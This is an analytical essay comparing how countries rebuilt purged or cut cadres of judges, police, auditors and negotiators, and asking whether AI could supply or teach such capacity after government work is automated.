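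In one Cambodian province, the number of criminal cases waiting for a hearing rose from just over 100 in late 1994 to 300 in July 1996. *Upholding the Right to Lawyer* (Soy and Hing, 2019) still described the country's lawyers as reluctant to explain fair-trial law, and blamed limited capacity, corruption and fear of political intimidation. After forty years of rebuilding, a shortage of trained people was evidently no longer the only obstacle, and it may not have been the main one.

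### China's lawyers after 22 years without a profession

China had about 2,500 full-time and 300 part-time lawyers in June 1957, according to *The Lawyer's System in China*. That summer the Communist Party widened its campaign against "rightists" and accused defence lawyers of helping criminals escape punishment. Many of the lawyers went to prison, and the government gradually abolished the profession. It began to restore the profession only in 1979, with a new criminal procedure law and a revived Ministry of Justice.

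Numbers then recovered almost at once:

| Year | Lawyers |
|---|---|
| 1957 | 2,800 |
| 1981 | 5,500 |
| 1986 | 21,546 |
| 1997 | 98,802 |

By the end of 1981, China had twice as many lawyers as in 1957 and slightly more per head. The 1957 level was easy to surpass, however, because it was only between four and five lawyers per million people. Growth continued for decades, and by 2022 a Ministry of Justice database listed 510,000 lawyers in private practice, according to China Justice Observer's *MOJ Announces Number of Chinese Lawyers in 2022* (2023).

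China also had survivors. If the ages of a profession's members are spread evenly between 25 and 65, 45% of them are still under 65 after 22 years. The real share in China must have been lower after prison and famine, and nobody seems to have counted how many of the 5,500 had practised before 1957. Some of those the government invited back feared another campaign. But the legal system of 1979 was largely that of 1954 with minor changes, as the American sinologist W. Allyn Rickett observed, so older lawyers and judges would have recognised most of it.

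China needed outsiders to teach areas of law that were new to it. The American legal scholar Jerome Cohen recalls in *What Big Data on China's Lawyers Fails to Mention* that in August 1979 a Beijing development corporation asked him to organise a course in international commercial law for city officials, none of whom had any legal training. China also sent students abroad to study Western law.

The quality of legal work recovered much more slowly than the number of lawyers. In 1993 alone the profession grew by 50.7%, far too fast for experienced lawyers to supervise the newcomers, and many lawyers of that decade lacked basic skills. Courts also took in demobilised soldiers as judges, which the legal scholar He Weifang criticised in a 1998 essay. China did not introduce a common national examination for new judges, prosecutors and lawyers until 2002, 23 years after the restoration began. By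 2004 it had 190,000 judges and 125,000 prosecutors, but Human Rights Watch's *China's Legal Profession* found that vast numbers of citizens still could not use the system to seek justice.

### West Germany takes its officials back

The Allies closed Germany's courts in 1945 and dismissed large numbers of officials for their part in the Nazi regime. In the American zone alone, well over 100,000 public employees had lost their posts by early 1946. Most trained judges had joined the Nazi Party, which made it hard to reopen the courts without them. The British at first let courts hire one former party member for each judge with a clean record, known as the piggyback rule, but dropped this limit in 1946.

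A federal law of May 1951 then gave most former officials a right to return to public service. It excluded people denazification tribunals had placed in the two worst categories. Public employers had to spend at least a fifth of their salary budgets on people the law covered. Many beneficiaries were career soldiers or refugees from Germany's lost eastern territories, rather than officials the Allies had dismissed. But the law completed a return that was already under way. The Federal Ministry of Justice later commissioned a history, *Die Akte Rosenburg* (2016) by Manfred Görtemaker and Christoph Safferling, which found that by 1957, 77% of the ministry's senior officials were former Nazi Party members.

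West Germany therefore had working ministries and courts within a few years and needed to train very few people from scratch. But its officials were unwilling to investigate their own past. No West German court ever issued a final conviction of a professional judge for his work on the People's Court, which had sentenced thousands of people to death for political offences.

The Soviet zone started with the same kind of judges but dismissed most of those who had been Nazi Party members. It trained "people's judges", often from working-class families, in courses that lasted six months at first and eventually two years. Within about five years, these judges held a large share of judicial posts. So a state with almost no usable reserve could fill its courts roughly as fast as one that took its old judges back. But the new judges had less experience, and they served the new communist rulers, since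 the short courses also selected for loyalty.

### Eastern Germany borrows officials

In 1990 East Germany had about 1,500 judges, the successors to the people's judges. This was roughly a third as many per head as West Germany had. East Germany had abolished its administrative courts, which hear citizens' complaints against the state, in 1952. After unification, commissions reviewed every judge who wanted to stay and kept fewer than half. The new eastern states had to replace the others and create thousands of additional posts.

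After reunification, the eastern German states borrowed officials from western partner states. North Rhine-Westphalia, for example, sent officials to Brandenburg. An often-quoted estimate is that around 35,000 people had gone east by the mid-1990s, including judges, prosecutors and land registry staff, some of whom came out of retirement. They received extra pay, nicknamed "bush money". They spoke the same language and knew the law that the east had just adopted, so they could decide cases from the first week while easterners learned the work beside them. Foreign advisers in Cambodia had neither advantage, and for the most part they could only advise.

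Even so, the work took most of a decade. Former owners and their heirs filed claims to more than two million properties in the east, and the land was difficult to sell or build on until an office had decided the claim. Officials had settled most of these claims by the end of the 1990s. Many of the borrowed westerners stayed, and three decades later westerners still held most senior judicial posts in the east.

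### Georgia replaces its traffic police

Georgia rebuilt a police service in months. In the summer of 2004, a few months after mass protests brought Mikheil Saakashvili to power, his government dismissed the entire traffic police, some 15,000 officers notorious for demanding bribes from drivers. It replaced them with a much smaller patrol force that had new uniforms and cars, far higher salaries and American help. The first recruits trained for only a few weeks. By around 2010, more than 80% of Georgians told pollsters they trusted the police, up from very few before the reform.

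Some of the reformers later said that the roads had been no more dangerous in the weeks when nobody patrolled them. If so, the old force had provided little capacity to lose. Patrol work is also quicker to learn than fraud investigation, and the government reformed its detective branches more gradually. Georgia's experience is good evidence that a state can quickly replace corrupt staff in a simple job when its leaders badly want to, but it offers little guidance about auditors or judges.

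### Iraq bars its reserve from working

Most of Iraq's trained officials were alive and nearby after the American-led invasion of 2003, but the occupying authorities banned many of them from public service. On 16 May, Paul Bremer, the American head of the governing Coalition Provisional Authority, removed everyone in the top four ranks of Saddam Hussein's ruling Ba'ath Party. The Middle East Institute notes that the ban also covered full party members of any rank who held posts in the top three levels of management. A week later, Bremer disbanded the army and the intelligence services, which together employed several hundred thousand people.

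Bremer expected the first order to affect about 20,000 people. Most estimates put the real number at 30,000 to 50,000. One member of the commission that ran the purge said it was up to 100,000, and that 80% of them could return as ordinary civil servants, though not in leading positions (newspaper report reproduced in Cole 2005, *De-Baathification Statistics*). Party rank was a poor guide to what someone had done. Many people had joined for the salary, since a primary school teacher who belonged to the party earned around $200 a month and one who didn't earned around $4.

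Iraq's Ministry of Education lost the most staff, with 16,149 dismissals by June 2004. Schools suffered so badly that the Coalition Provisional Authority ordered many of the dismissed employees back to work, according to *Iraq's De-Baathification Still Haunts the Country, Holds Lessons for Others* (2013), a research summary by the International Center for Transitional Justice. Teachers can return to a classroom within weeks of such an order. The order was a partial remedy at best, since universities also lost about 1,700 professors and staff and Iraqi politicians continued the purge.

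The army and police had to grow from new recruits, many of whom went on patrol after eight weeks of basic training. In November 2004 most of the police in Mosul, one of Iraq's largest cities, abandoned their posts when insurgents attacked. By around 2010 the army and police had well over half a million members on paper. In June 2014 Islamic State fighters, some of whose units were commanded by the army's former officers, took Mosul from a government force many times their size. A few months later the prime minister announced that 50,000 soldiers existed only on the payroll. Corruption and sectarian appointments contributed heavily to the collapse, but eleven years and more than $20 billion of American aid had evidently produced far more personnel than capacity.

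The Iraq Inquiry, a British public inquiry into the war, found that Britain's help went overwhelmingly to Iraq's army and police, and that its projects for judges and prisons were very small by comparison. The inquiry also concluded that removing only the top three ranks of the Ba'ath Party could have done far less damage. Jay Garner, Bremer's predecessor, had wanted to remove only the top two, or about 6,000 people.

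ICTJ's *A Bitter Legacy* (2013) criticises Iraq's purge for dismissing people by rank rather than conduct, and links it to instability in the government and the army as late as 2010. The intense violence of those years makes it impossible to say how much of the country's administrative weakness came from lost staff. Supporters of the purge often compared it to denazification in Germany, but they seem to have had in mind the dismissals of 1945 rather than the law of 1951.

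### Turkey fills its courts with beginners

After a failed coup in July 2016, the Turkish government dismissed nearly 150,000 people from public jobs, including almost a third of judges and prosecutors, according to the Human Rights Foundation (2019). It accused many of them of links to the movement of Fethullah Gülen, the cleric it blamed for the coup. Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey's judicial board replaces 154 judges* reports that a senior official of the council that appoints judges counted 4,521 dismissed judges and prosecutors by July 2017. The outlet operates in exile and is critical of the government, but the figure is the council's own. The police had also arrested 2,431 members of the judiciary, so part of Turkey's reserve of trained judges and prosecutors was in prison.

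Turkey's law faculties kept working, and the government recruited quickly. In March 2018 İsmail Rüştü Cirit, head of the country's highest appeal court, said that around half of the judges had only two or three years' experience. Hürriyet Daily News' *Half of new Turkish judges and prosecutors are inexperienced* applies this figure to 18,000 new appointments, which is hard to believe when about 4,500 people had lost their posts. He was probably describing the judiciary as a whole. In 2020 Reuters' *How Turkey's courts turned on Erdogan's foes* similarly reported that at least 45% of some 21,000 judges and prosecutors had three years' experience or less.

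In a service that hires steadily and keeps people for thirty years, that share would be about 10%. Before the purge, Turkey had about 15,000 judges and prosecutors. Within four years it had more than that, but roughly 9,500 of the new total were near-beginners. Spending more could not have shortened the wait for a judge with ten years on the bench. The first recruits hired after the coup attempt reached that point only in 2026, and not all of them lasted. In one later round of dismissals, 19 of the 26 judges and prosecutors removed had been appointed since the coup attempt, according to Duvar English's *Judges and prosecutors recently dismissed due to 'ties with Gülen' appointed after July 15*.

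It is hard to tell whether this made the courts perform worse, since the purge also created an enormous amount of work. The authorities investigated more than half a million people, and about 30,000 were still awaiting trial in late 2019, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Stockholm Center for Freedom. Longer delays could therefore result from inexperience or from the extra cases. Fear may also have affected the courts, since judges who had seen a third of their colleagues removed had good reason to avoid acquitting anyone the government disliked. No study seems to have separated these effects.

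### Losing people compared with losing buildings

German universities provide a cleaner test of the effects of losing people. In April 1933 the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists. A decade later Allied bombs destroyed many university buildings. In *Bombs, brains, and science*, Waldinger (2016) used the two events to compare the effects of losing people and losing facilities on physics, chemistry and mathematics departments in Germany and Austria.

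The design works because neither event depended much on how well a department was doing. Göttingen, then one of the best places in the world for mathematics, lost more than half of its mathematicians, while other departments lost nobody. Bombs hit some laboratories and missed others in the same city. Waldinger could therefore compare departments that had heavy losses with those that had none, both before the events and at intervals until 1980. He measured output by publications in leading journals, with and without weighting them by citations.

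| Loss | Fall in output in the short run | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of scientists | 0.2 standard deviations | Still measurable in 1980 |
| 10% of buildings | 0.05 standard deviations | Gone by 1961 |

If output follows a bell curve, the fall of 0.2 standard deviations from losing people takes a department from the middle of the ranking to about the 42nd percentile. The fall of 0.05 from losing the same share of its buildings takes it only to the 48th. Losing people did four times as much damage, and that damage was still there almost half a century after the dismissals.

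One likely reason is that good scientists attract and choose other good scientists, so a department that lost its best people went on to make weaker appointments. An audit office could have the same trouble if nobody on its hiring panels can recognise a promising auditor. But research depends on a few exceptional people far more than most administration does, and the loss of leading scientists did particular harm. A tax office mostly needs large numbers of competent people, whom a state can train. Waldinger's result is therefore stronger evidence that losing people matters than that an office would take fifty years to recover. The departments also stayed open and had plenty of applicants throughout, and their students never stopped learning from experienced scientists, yet the losses persisted.

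### What the faster cases had in common

The times in this table run from the start of rebuilding, and several of them are rough judgments.

| Case | Trained people lost | Who remained | Who taught or filled in | Numbers recovered | Performance recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambodia, courts, from 1979 | Nearly all of 400–600 | 6–12 people | Barely trained locals, then foreign advisers | Not after 16 years | Still poor after 17 years |
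| China, lawyers, from 1979 | About 2,800 | Survivors, 22 years older | Returning lawyers, universities, foreigners | About 2 years | Decades |
| West Germany, officials, from 1945 | Well over 100,000 in the American zone | Most of those dismissed | Little training needed | By the early 1950s | A few years for routine work |
| Eastern Germany, courts, from 1990 | Over half of about 1,500 judges | Under half | Western officials | About 5 years | Most of a decade |
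| Georgia, traffic police, from 2004 | About 15,000 | Few, and few needed | Short courses with American help | Months, for a smaller force | Months to a few years |
| Iraq, ministries and forces, from 2003 | 30,000–50,000 officials, several hundred thousand soldiers | Most, but many under a ban | American and allied trainers | About 5 to 7 years for army and police | Not by 2014 |
| Turkey, judges and prosecutors, from 2016 | About 4,500 | Two-thirds | Remaining judges, law faculties | Under 4 years | Unknown |

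Seven cases are too few to separate the causes, because countries that differ in one respect usually differ in several. West Germany, for example, was a literate industrial country with American aid, while Cambodia was among the poorest in the world. Still, some comparisons are more informative than others.

A *trained reserve* seems to make the largest difference to how much experience a rebuilt service has. West Germany and Iraq both had large reserves. West Germany took most of its people back within six years, while Iraq kept many out for longer and gave some of them a reason to fight the state. Comparing the two German zones suggests that a reserve matters less for headcount, since short courses can fill posts about as quickly. China's experience suggests that a reserve can still be somewhat useful after two decades, though it shrinks each year and its members get no practice.

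An automated state would, in one respect, find it easier to rehire its former officials than these countries did. West Germany's old officials had served the dictatorship, so every reinstatement was morally compromising and politically risky. A reforming minister could take back all the auditors who lost their jobs to software five years ago without having to vet them for crimes.

Outsiders helped most when they could do the work themselves rather than only describe it. A West German judge in Brandenburg could start clearing cases immediately. A French or American judge in a Cambodian province knew a different legal system, probably needed an interpreter and had no authority to decide anything. The number of outside advisers may therefore matter less than how closely their law and language match those of the country they are helping.

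Turkey could find thousands of law graduates in a couple of years because its law schools were working, while Cambodia had to start with three-month courses. But schools produce beginners, and nearly half of Turkey's judges ended up being new, even though the country had good law faculties and two-thirds of its old judiciary, which is more than almost any of the other cases had.

Whether any of this got used depended on money and political will. In 1996 Cambodia's interior and defence ministries received almost 30% of the budget, while the justice ministry received, by most accounts, less than 1%. The 42 judges who had finished training had no courts to go to, a loss that a shortage of teachers cannot explain. At the other extreme, Georgia's leaders wanted a new patrol force so much that they accepted having no patrol force for a while.

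### Full courts that did not restrain rulers

Although most of these governments rebuilt a staff that served them, few rebuilt any check on their own power. Cambodia's judges took instructions from the minister of justice by telephone. China's 1980 regulations defined lawyers as "state legal workers". A law that took effect in 1997 redefined them as people who provide legal services to the public, but in July 2015 the police detained or questioned around 300 human rights lawyers and activists. In Georgia, riot police broke up opposition protests in November 2007 with tear gas and rubber bullets, and special forces raided the main opposition television station. Turkey's Constitutional Court ruled in January 2018 that two jailed journalists should go free, but ordinary criminal courts refused to release them.

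If the aim is to restore a check on power, the times in the table are closer to a minimum than an estimate. They measure how long a state took to get officials, but a check also needs officials who can act against the people who appointed them. Poland and Hungary had plenty of trained judges but still had trouble keeping them independent.

Germany provides the two clearest exceptions. The Federal Constitutional Court, which opened in 1951, was small enough to fill without relying entirely on the old judiciary. Exiles supplied judges whom the country could not have found in its own courtrooms. Rudolf Katz, the court's first vice-president, had fled Nazi Germany in 1933, and Gerhard Leibholz, one of its most influential judges, had fled in 1938. In 1961 the court stopped Chancellor Konrad Adenauer from setting up a television channel under federal control. In eastern Germany, new administrative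 courts gave citizens a way to challenge officials that they had not had for almost forty years, and western judges were available to run them. The constitutional court and the eastern courts also operated in a state where the government could lose an election and expected to obey rulings. Cambodia's 1993 constitution provided for the same, but its politicians ignored it.

### If many countries automated at once

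None of these countries lost its officials to software, so any lesson for automated states has to be inferred from different circumstances. Still, if many countries automated at the same time, they could lack some of the conditions that sped up the faster recoveries.

Outside help is the source of recovery most at risk if other countries automate too. Eastern Germany recovered quickly because West Germany, which had the same law and language, had around 18,000 judges and could spare some. If North Rhine-Westphalia had automated its courts in 1970, it could have sent Brandenburg statutes, old judgments and software in 1990, but few people who had decided a case. Exile would also stop being a way to stay in practice. András Baka could return to Hungarian public life after fifteen years, and Leibholz to a German court after the war, partly because other countries and institutions still had work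 for people like them.

Automation in other countries would not make the domestic reserve age any faster. But after about forty years, almost nobody in that reserve would have worked in the old way, and the usual substitute, people from abroad with that experience, might be gone too.

The effect on schools is harder to predict. Universities teach law partly because employers hire lawyers, and they would probably drop courses in manual auditing or registry practice once no office wanted graduates with that training. General legal education might survive for other reasons. The books might survive too, since an automated state would have no motive to destroy them as the Khmer Rouge did.

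However, countries are unlikely to automate at the same pace. Those that can't afford the systems, or whose courts forbid them, might keep human officials for decades longer. A rich state that wanted to restore its tax audits might then have to ask a poorer one for instructors, reversing the usual direction of technical assistance. Those instructors would have the same difficulty with unfamiliar laws and languages that foreign judges had in Cambodia.

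## Rebuilding after peaceful staff cuts and transfers of work

Democracies have also lost trained officials without a purge or a war. Budget cuts removed about 20,000 police officers in England and Wales and thousands of auditors from the American tax service. Britain left its trade negotiations to the European Commission for more than forty years. These losses resemble automation more closely than Cambodia's or Iraq's do. Nobody killed or banned the people who knew the work, and the governments that later wanted the capacity back had money, working universities and retired staff to call on.

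### Police numbers in England and Wales

The number of officers in frontline roles fell from about 123,400 in March 2010 to 103,300 in March 2019, according to the Home Office's *Police workforce, England and Wales* (2026). Boris Johnson's government then promised 20,000 more officers. Forces began recruiting in September 2019, and the first recruits started training a month later (UK Parliament's *The Police Uplift Programme*, a committee report). The plan was to increase officer numbers from 128,434 to 148,434 by March 2023 at a cost of £3.6 billion (National Audit Office's *The Police Uplift Programme*, 2022), or £180,000 for each additional officer.

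The police forces met the target on time, restoring the number of officers in three and a half years. To grow by 20,000, they had to recruit 46,505 people, because they also had to replace officers who retired or left (National Audit Office's *Police recruitment target hit*).

The rest of the police workforce did not recover along with officer numbers. In March 2026, the forces' total paid staff, including civilian employees and community support officers, was still 4.1% below its 2010 level. The government had tied the money to officer numbers, so chief constables had little freedom to hire anyone else. As a result, some new officers did office jobs that civilians could have done more cheaply, according to the Institute for Government's *Performance Tracker 2025* (2025).

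### Officers with five years' experience

Experience recovered more slowly than staff numbers. This table uses Home Office figures. The totals for 2020 and 2023 and the entire last column are calculated from them.

| March | Officers | Under five years' service | Five years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 131,500 | 35,515 (27.0%) | about 96,000 |
| 2023 | about 149,400 | 53,774 (36.0%) | about 95,600 |
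| 2025 | 148,452 | 46,992 (31.7%) | 101,460 |
| 2026 | 147,822 | 43,525 (29.4%) | 104,297 |

Between 2020 and 2023, the police gained about 18,000 officers, but the number with at least five years' service did not increase. That number rose slightly the next year, then faster over the following two years as the first of the new recruits reached five years' service. In March 2016, the forces had about 124,000 full-time equivalent officers, of whom 14.4% had under five years' service and roughly 106,000 had five years or more. In 2026, the police had about 20,000 more officers than in 2016, but slightly fewer with at least five years' service.

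The 14.4% is a poor target, though, because forces had hired very few people between 2010 and 2013, and a service that stops hiring looks more experienced each year until its veterans retire. At recent rates of joining and leaving, the share with under five years' service would settle at around 24%, so 29.4% may be fairly close to normal. The data also exaggerate inexperience somewhat, because some forces count service from the start of an officer's current job, and officers who leave and come back start again from zero.

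The hiring stop has left a shortage of mid-career officers. In 2026, only 9.8% of officers had between 10 and 15 years' service, compared with 23.6% who had between 5 and 10. The missing officers would now be supervising and teaching recruits. The Institute for Government reports that some new officers had mentors who had only just finished their own two-year probation. Auditors warned in 2022 that training recruits left experienced officers with less time for police work (Thompson, 2022, *Warning over challenges to uplift programme*).

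### The shortage of detectives

Detectives have been especially hard to replace. The Institute for Government reports that in almost every force, trainees filled half of the posts for investigating rape and other serious sexual offences. Most frontline officers had no specific training in fraud. At the end of 2025, Northamptonshire's force had 267 qualified investigators for 419 posts (Police Professional's *Northamptonshire rated inadequate on crime investigation as victim outcomes fall*). Thames Valley Police had filled 80.1% of its equivalent posts, but many of the people in them were not fully accredited (Police Professional's *TVP assigning rape cases to unqualified investigators, inspection finds*). Inspectors had criticised both forces, so shortages elsewhere may be less severe.

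Police forces are short of detectives partly because officers don't want the job. Detectives work long hours and have lost some of their allowances, and more of their cases now involve domestic abuse and sexual violence, which some officers find too distressing. A force can therefore lack detectives even when enough of its officers could learn the work. In *Caseloads, culture, and capacity* (James, Cox and Carr, 2025), 45 detectives in five forces described rising caseloads and growing volumes of digital evidence as further strains.

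Some police forces have brought back retired staff. Greater Manchester Police appointed 12 retired detectives to coach trainees (Rowe, in *Police inspectors on investigation*). Twelve people are too few to clear a large force's backlog, but each can teach several trainees without giving up cases of their own.

### Charge rates and what else changed

In the year to March 2016, 11.1% of victim-based offences, such as theft and assault, led to a charge or court summons. The rate fell to 4.6% in the year to March 2022, in the middle of the recruitment programme, then rose to 7.3% in the year to March 2026 (Home Office, *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026*, 2026). The latest figure will rise a little, because police were still investigating 6.9% of that year's offences.

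Lost skill does not explain the whole fall in the charge rate, because the police now record more of the crimes that people report to them, including old offences they have little chance of solving. According to *Criminal justice statistics* (2026), recorded crime excluding fraud grew from 3.90 million offences in the year to March 2016 to 5.24 million ten years later. If the number of charges had stayed the same, that growth alone would have cut a charge rate of 11.1% to about 8.3%. This estimate is rough because the totals include offences without a direct victim.

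The number of charges fell, but so did crime. Victim surveys suggest that crime, excluding fraud and some other offences, halved between 2009/10 and 2024/25. The Institute for Government found that charges and other sanctions tracked this decline much more closely than they tracked officer numbers, possibly because the police mostly charge people who are easy to identify, and such cases become rarer as crime falls. Inexperience probably matters more for rape and serious violence, which make up a small share of all charges.

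The median time from an offence to a charge also rose, from 14 days in 2015/16 to 41 in 2024/25. Inexperienced officers and the evidence from phones and video footage both contributed to this. Since late 2020, the police have also had to prepare a nearly complete case file, with private details blacked out, before prosecutors decide whether to charge anyone.

Inspectors judge the quality of investigations more directly. By September 2026, they had assessed 13 forces in their latest round and rated none good at investigating crime, four adequate, seven in need of improvement and two inadequate. They saw little progress since the previous round (Police Professional's *HMICFRS 'extremely disappointed' as forces fail to improve crime investigations* (2026)). Officers had trouble with basic tasks such as gathering evidence in the first hour. So seven years after recruitment began, the forces had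 not clearly restored their performance, although nobody has measured how much of the gap is due to inexperience.

### British trade negotiators

When Britain joined the European Community in 1973, the European Commission took over its trade negotiations. British officials still helped to set the Commission's instructions and argued over the results, but they no longer led the talks. By the referendum of June 2016, anyone who had led trade talks before 1973 had retired. Press estimates that year put the number of British civil servants with recent negotiating experience at between 20 and 40, compared with about 600 trade specialists at the Commission. The figures were unaudited and depended on who counted as a negotiator.

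The government had about 45 people working on trade policy at the time of the referendum. Within about a year, the new Department for International Trade had more than 200, and later several hundred. New Zealand offered to lend Britain some of its negotiators. In 2017, the department appointed Crawford Falconer, a former New Zealand ambassador to the World Trade Organization, as its chief trade negotiation adviser, and the Foreign Office's staff academy started teaching trade policy. The Commission had more experience than any of these sources of expertise, but it was now negotiating against Britain.

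The department's first big job was to replace the EU's agreements with about 60 countries. This was relatively easy because it could mostly copy their terms, and it had finished by the end of 2020, four and a half years after the referendum. The first agreement it negotiated from scratch, with Australia, followed in December 2021.

The merits of that agreement are disputed. George Eustice, who had been environment secretary during the talks, told the House of Commons in November 2022 that Britain had given away far too much for far too little in return. He blamed the deadline that Liz Truss, then trade secretary, had set for the G7 summit in June 2021, and he wanted Falconer replaced. If he was right about the deadline, more experienced negotiators might have had the same weak bargaining position.

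The National Audit Office examined the negotiations in December 2021 and found progress on an ambitious programme. In March 2022, the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee warned that the agreements might bring little economic benefit unless the department helped businesses use them. The International Trade Committee complained that Parliament had too little opportunity to scrutinise the Australian agreement. The committees mainly criticised how ministers ran trade policy, and their criticisms don't show how skilled the new negotiators were.

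The government also missed its target of having free trade agreements cover 80% of British trade by the end of 2022. Meeting it depended heavily on an agreement with the United States, which had lost interest, so the failure is weak evidence about negotiating skill.

Trade negotiation is the most encouraging case for a state that has automated. Britain had not led negotiations for more than forty years, yet it signed new agreements within six years. But it needed only a few hundred people, and general training in law and economics covered much of what they had to know. Other countries had kept negotiating, so Britain could hire experienced negotiators such as Falconer.

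### The United States tax service

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) lost enforcement staff to budget cuts. In 2020, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the agency's enforcement resources had fallen by about 30% since 2010. Between 2010 and 2018, the share of tax returns that the IRS audited fell by 46% for individuals and 37% for corporations. The number of revenue agents, who handle the more complicated audits, dropped from about 14,000 in 2010 to a little over 8,000 in 2022.

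In August 2022, Congress gave the IRS about $80 billion over ten years, more than half of it for enforcement. By early 2025, the agency had roughly 11,700 revenue agents and had replaced, in two and a half years, more than half of the revenue agents it had lost.

The new agents were not yet as productive as the old ones. In its budget requests, the IRS assumes that new enforcement staff reach full productivity in their third year. Learning to audit large partnerships and multinational companies probably takes longer. Training newcomers also takes up experienced agents' time.

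The IRS said that by September 2024 it had collected $1.3 billion from wealthy people who had not paid tax debts or had not filed returns. The agency already knew about most of that money, so collecting it took far less judgment than finding hidden profits. Revenue can thus rise well before an agency regains the skill to conduct complex audits.

Most agents hired in 2023 and 2024 would have reached their third year in 2025 or 2026. The Trump administration took office in January 2025 and started dismissing probationary employees within weeks, although courts ordered some reinstated. The agency's inspector general reported that by March the IRS had lost 31% of its revenue agents, counting those who had agreed to resign. That would leave about 8,100 agents, fewer than before the hiring began. Congress had also taken back about half of the $80 billion.

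In May 2025, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that better technology and AI could make up for the missing agents. The IRS had used AI in 2023 to help choose large partnerships for audit, and better choices help agents use their time more productively. But agents still had to carry out the audits, so the example doesn't show that the IRS could manage with a third fewer agents.

### Headcount against experience

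| Case | Numbers restored | Performance restored | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police, from 2019 | Officers in 3.5 years; total workforce not by 2026 | Not clearly by 2026 | More recorded crime, digital evidence, new rules on case files |
| Trade negotiators, from 2016 | Several hundred within a few years | 4.5 years to copy agreements, 5.5 to sign a new one | Political deadlines, less bargaining power than the EU |
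| Tax service, from 2022 | Just over half the lost agents in 2.5 years, then lost again | Not reached | Congress withdrew money, a new president cut staff |

In all three cases, the government could add people quickly once it decided to pay for them. This is evidence against any claim that a wealthy democracy would need a generation to refill its offices. The police and tax cases also show why the number of filled posts is a poor measure of whether a check works. A government could truthfully report that it had restored every detective's post while the detectives filling those posts were still learning how to question a suspect.

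The police figures are a rough test of the rebuilding model's assumption that the number of experienced staff could grow by 20% a year. From 2023 to 2026, the number of officers with at least five years' service grew by about 3% a year. The forces were hiring to a fixed target and could have grown faster, and many officers become competent well before five years. Even so, 20% a year looks optimistic for a large service, and a state that had automated its police would have far fewer experienced officers to start from.

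Of the three cases, the tax service comes closest to a loss that can't be reversed in practice. Its reform window lasted less than two and a half years, and a new agent took about that long to become fully useful. But the loss is not permanent, because thousands of revenue agents still work there and many of those who left in 2025 now do tax work for private firms. A later government could hire some of them back if it can match what those firms pay.

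None of the three services had stopped work entirely, though Britain had stopped leading its own trade talks. The police kept investigating crimes and the IRS kept auditing companies throughout the cuts, so both always had some people who could teach new staff, whereas an automated service might have none.

### When the government doesn't want the check back

The British governments wanted the capacity they were rebuilding. More police officers are popular with voters, and ministers needed trade agreements to show that leaving the EU had been worthwhile. Neither programme threatened the ministers who funded it. Ministers have no such incentive to fund an audit office that investigates them.

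A government hostile to checks on its power has little reason to preserve the conditions for a later recovery. Schools for auditors and investigators would train its future opponents. Returning retirees might remember how the office used to treat the kinds of cases it now ignores. Published figures on staff experience, like those for the British police, would help critics show what had been lost. The government could prevent a recovery without banning anyone, by closing the training posts, letting the pool of former staff grow old and leaving the remaining know-how with a friendly contractor.

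A later reforming government could reopen the schools and spend more, but it could not recover the years when nobody trained. It might also lose power before its recruits were ready, as happened with the IRS.

Until now, even a government that disliked scrutiny has needed tax auditors to raise money and detectives to catch ordinary criminals. Those employees could later investigate the government's friends if somebody gave them permission. A government that could collect taxes and solve burglaries with software would have much less reason to keep those employees.

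## Whether AI could supply the missing capacity

A reforming government might not need those employees back. It would inherit software that assesses taxes, reads case files and ranks suspects, and anyone who can log in can use it. The finance minister in the invented country could type in the name of the construction firm and have an audit report by evening.

If AI can supply the missing capacity, her country can still conduct audits even though it has lost its auditors, and it matters little that training new ones would take twenty years.

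AI could also add capacity faster than any training programme. Kulveit and colleagues point out that human expertise takes years to develop and can't be copied directly, while a company can replicate an AI system for the cost of the computing. In the rebuilding model, an office needed 23 years to grow from 100 experienced officials to 10,000. A state with one competent AI auditor could run 10,000 copies as soon as it had the computers.

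### AI as a substitute for staff

In 2025, OpenAI published GDPval, a test of AI models on realistic tasks from 44 occupations, including several in government. Experienced professionals compared each model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. They rated the best model's work at least as good as the expert's in just under half of the comparisons. By December, OpenAI claimed that its newest model had reached about 71% on the same measure, and models have improved since. OpenAI designed the test and sells some of the models, but the results are still good evidence that software can draft an audit report.

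Each GDPval task comes with instructions and the relevant files and ends with a finished piece of work. A real audit starts earlier, with a hunch about a firm, and the auditor has to find the relevant records, including any the firm has hidden. Small errors also add up over a long case. If an AI agent, a system that takes actions as well as answering questions, gets each of 40 steps right 99% of the time, and one mistake spoils the case, only 67% of its cases will be sound. At 99.9% per step, 96% will be. Human auditors make mistakes too, but they usually have a supervisor who has done the job and knows where mistakes tend to occur.

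### AI as a teacher and an archive

AI could also help people relearn the work. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support workers at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. With the assistant, workers resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and beginners gained the most. Workers with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as workers with more than six months' experience who didn't. Those who had used it for some time kept part of their gain when it was unavailable, which suggests they had learned from it.

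Experiments in schools and universities give mixed results. *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* (Kestin and colleagues, 2025) found that Harvard physics students learned about twice as much from a carefully designed AI tutor as from a good class. *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Turkish high-school students practised maths with an ordinary chatbot. On a later exam without AI, they scored 17% lower than students who had never had the chatbot. A version that gave hints instead of answers avoided the harm but did not raise exam scores.

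None of these people were learning to audit a company. A support worker finds out within the hour whether her advice worked, while an auditor may wait two years for a tribunal to uphold her finding. AI could shorten that wait if the state has kept its old files. A tutor program could give a novice a case from before automation, ask which invoices she would question, and then show her what the auditor found. This would ease the shortage of teachers, the main cause of delay in the rebuilding model, although the program couldn't teach her what the auditor knew but never wrote down.

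Old software is another kind of record that AI can help people read. In 2025, Morgan Stanley said that its in-house AI tool had reviewed nine million lines of old code that year, explained in plain English what the code did, and saved programmers 280,000 hours. Such a tool could have helped New Jersey in 2020, when its governor was appealing for volunteers who knew COBOL. But a description of what a rule in the code does may not explain why an office adopted it.

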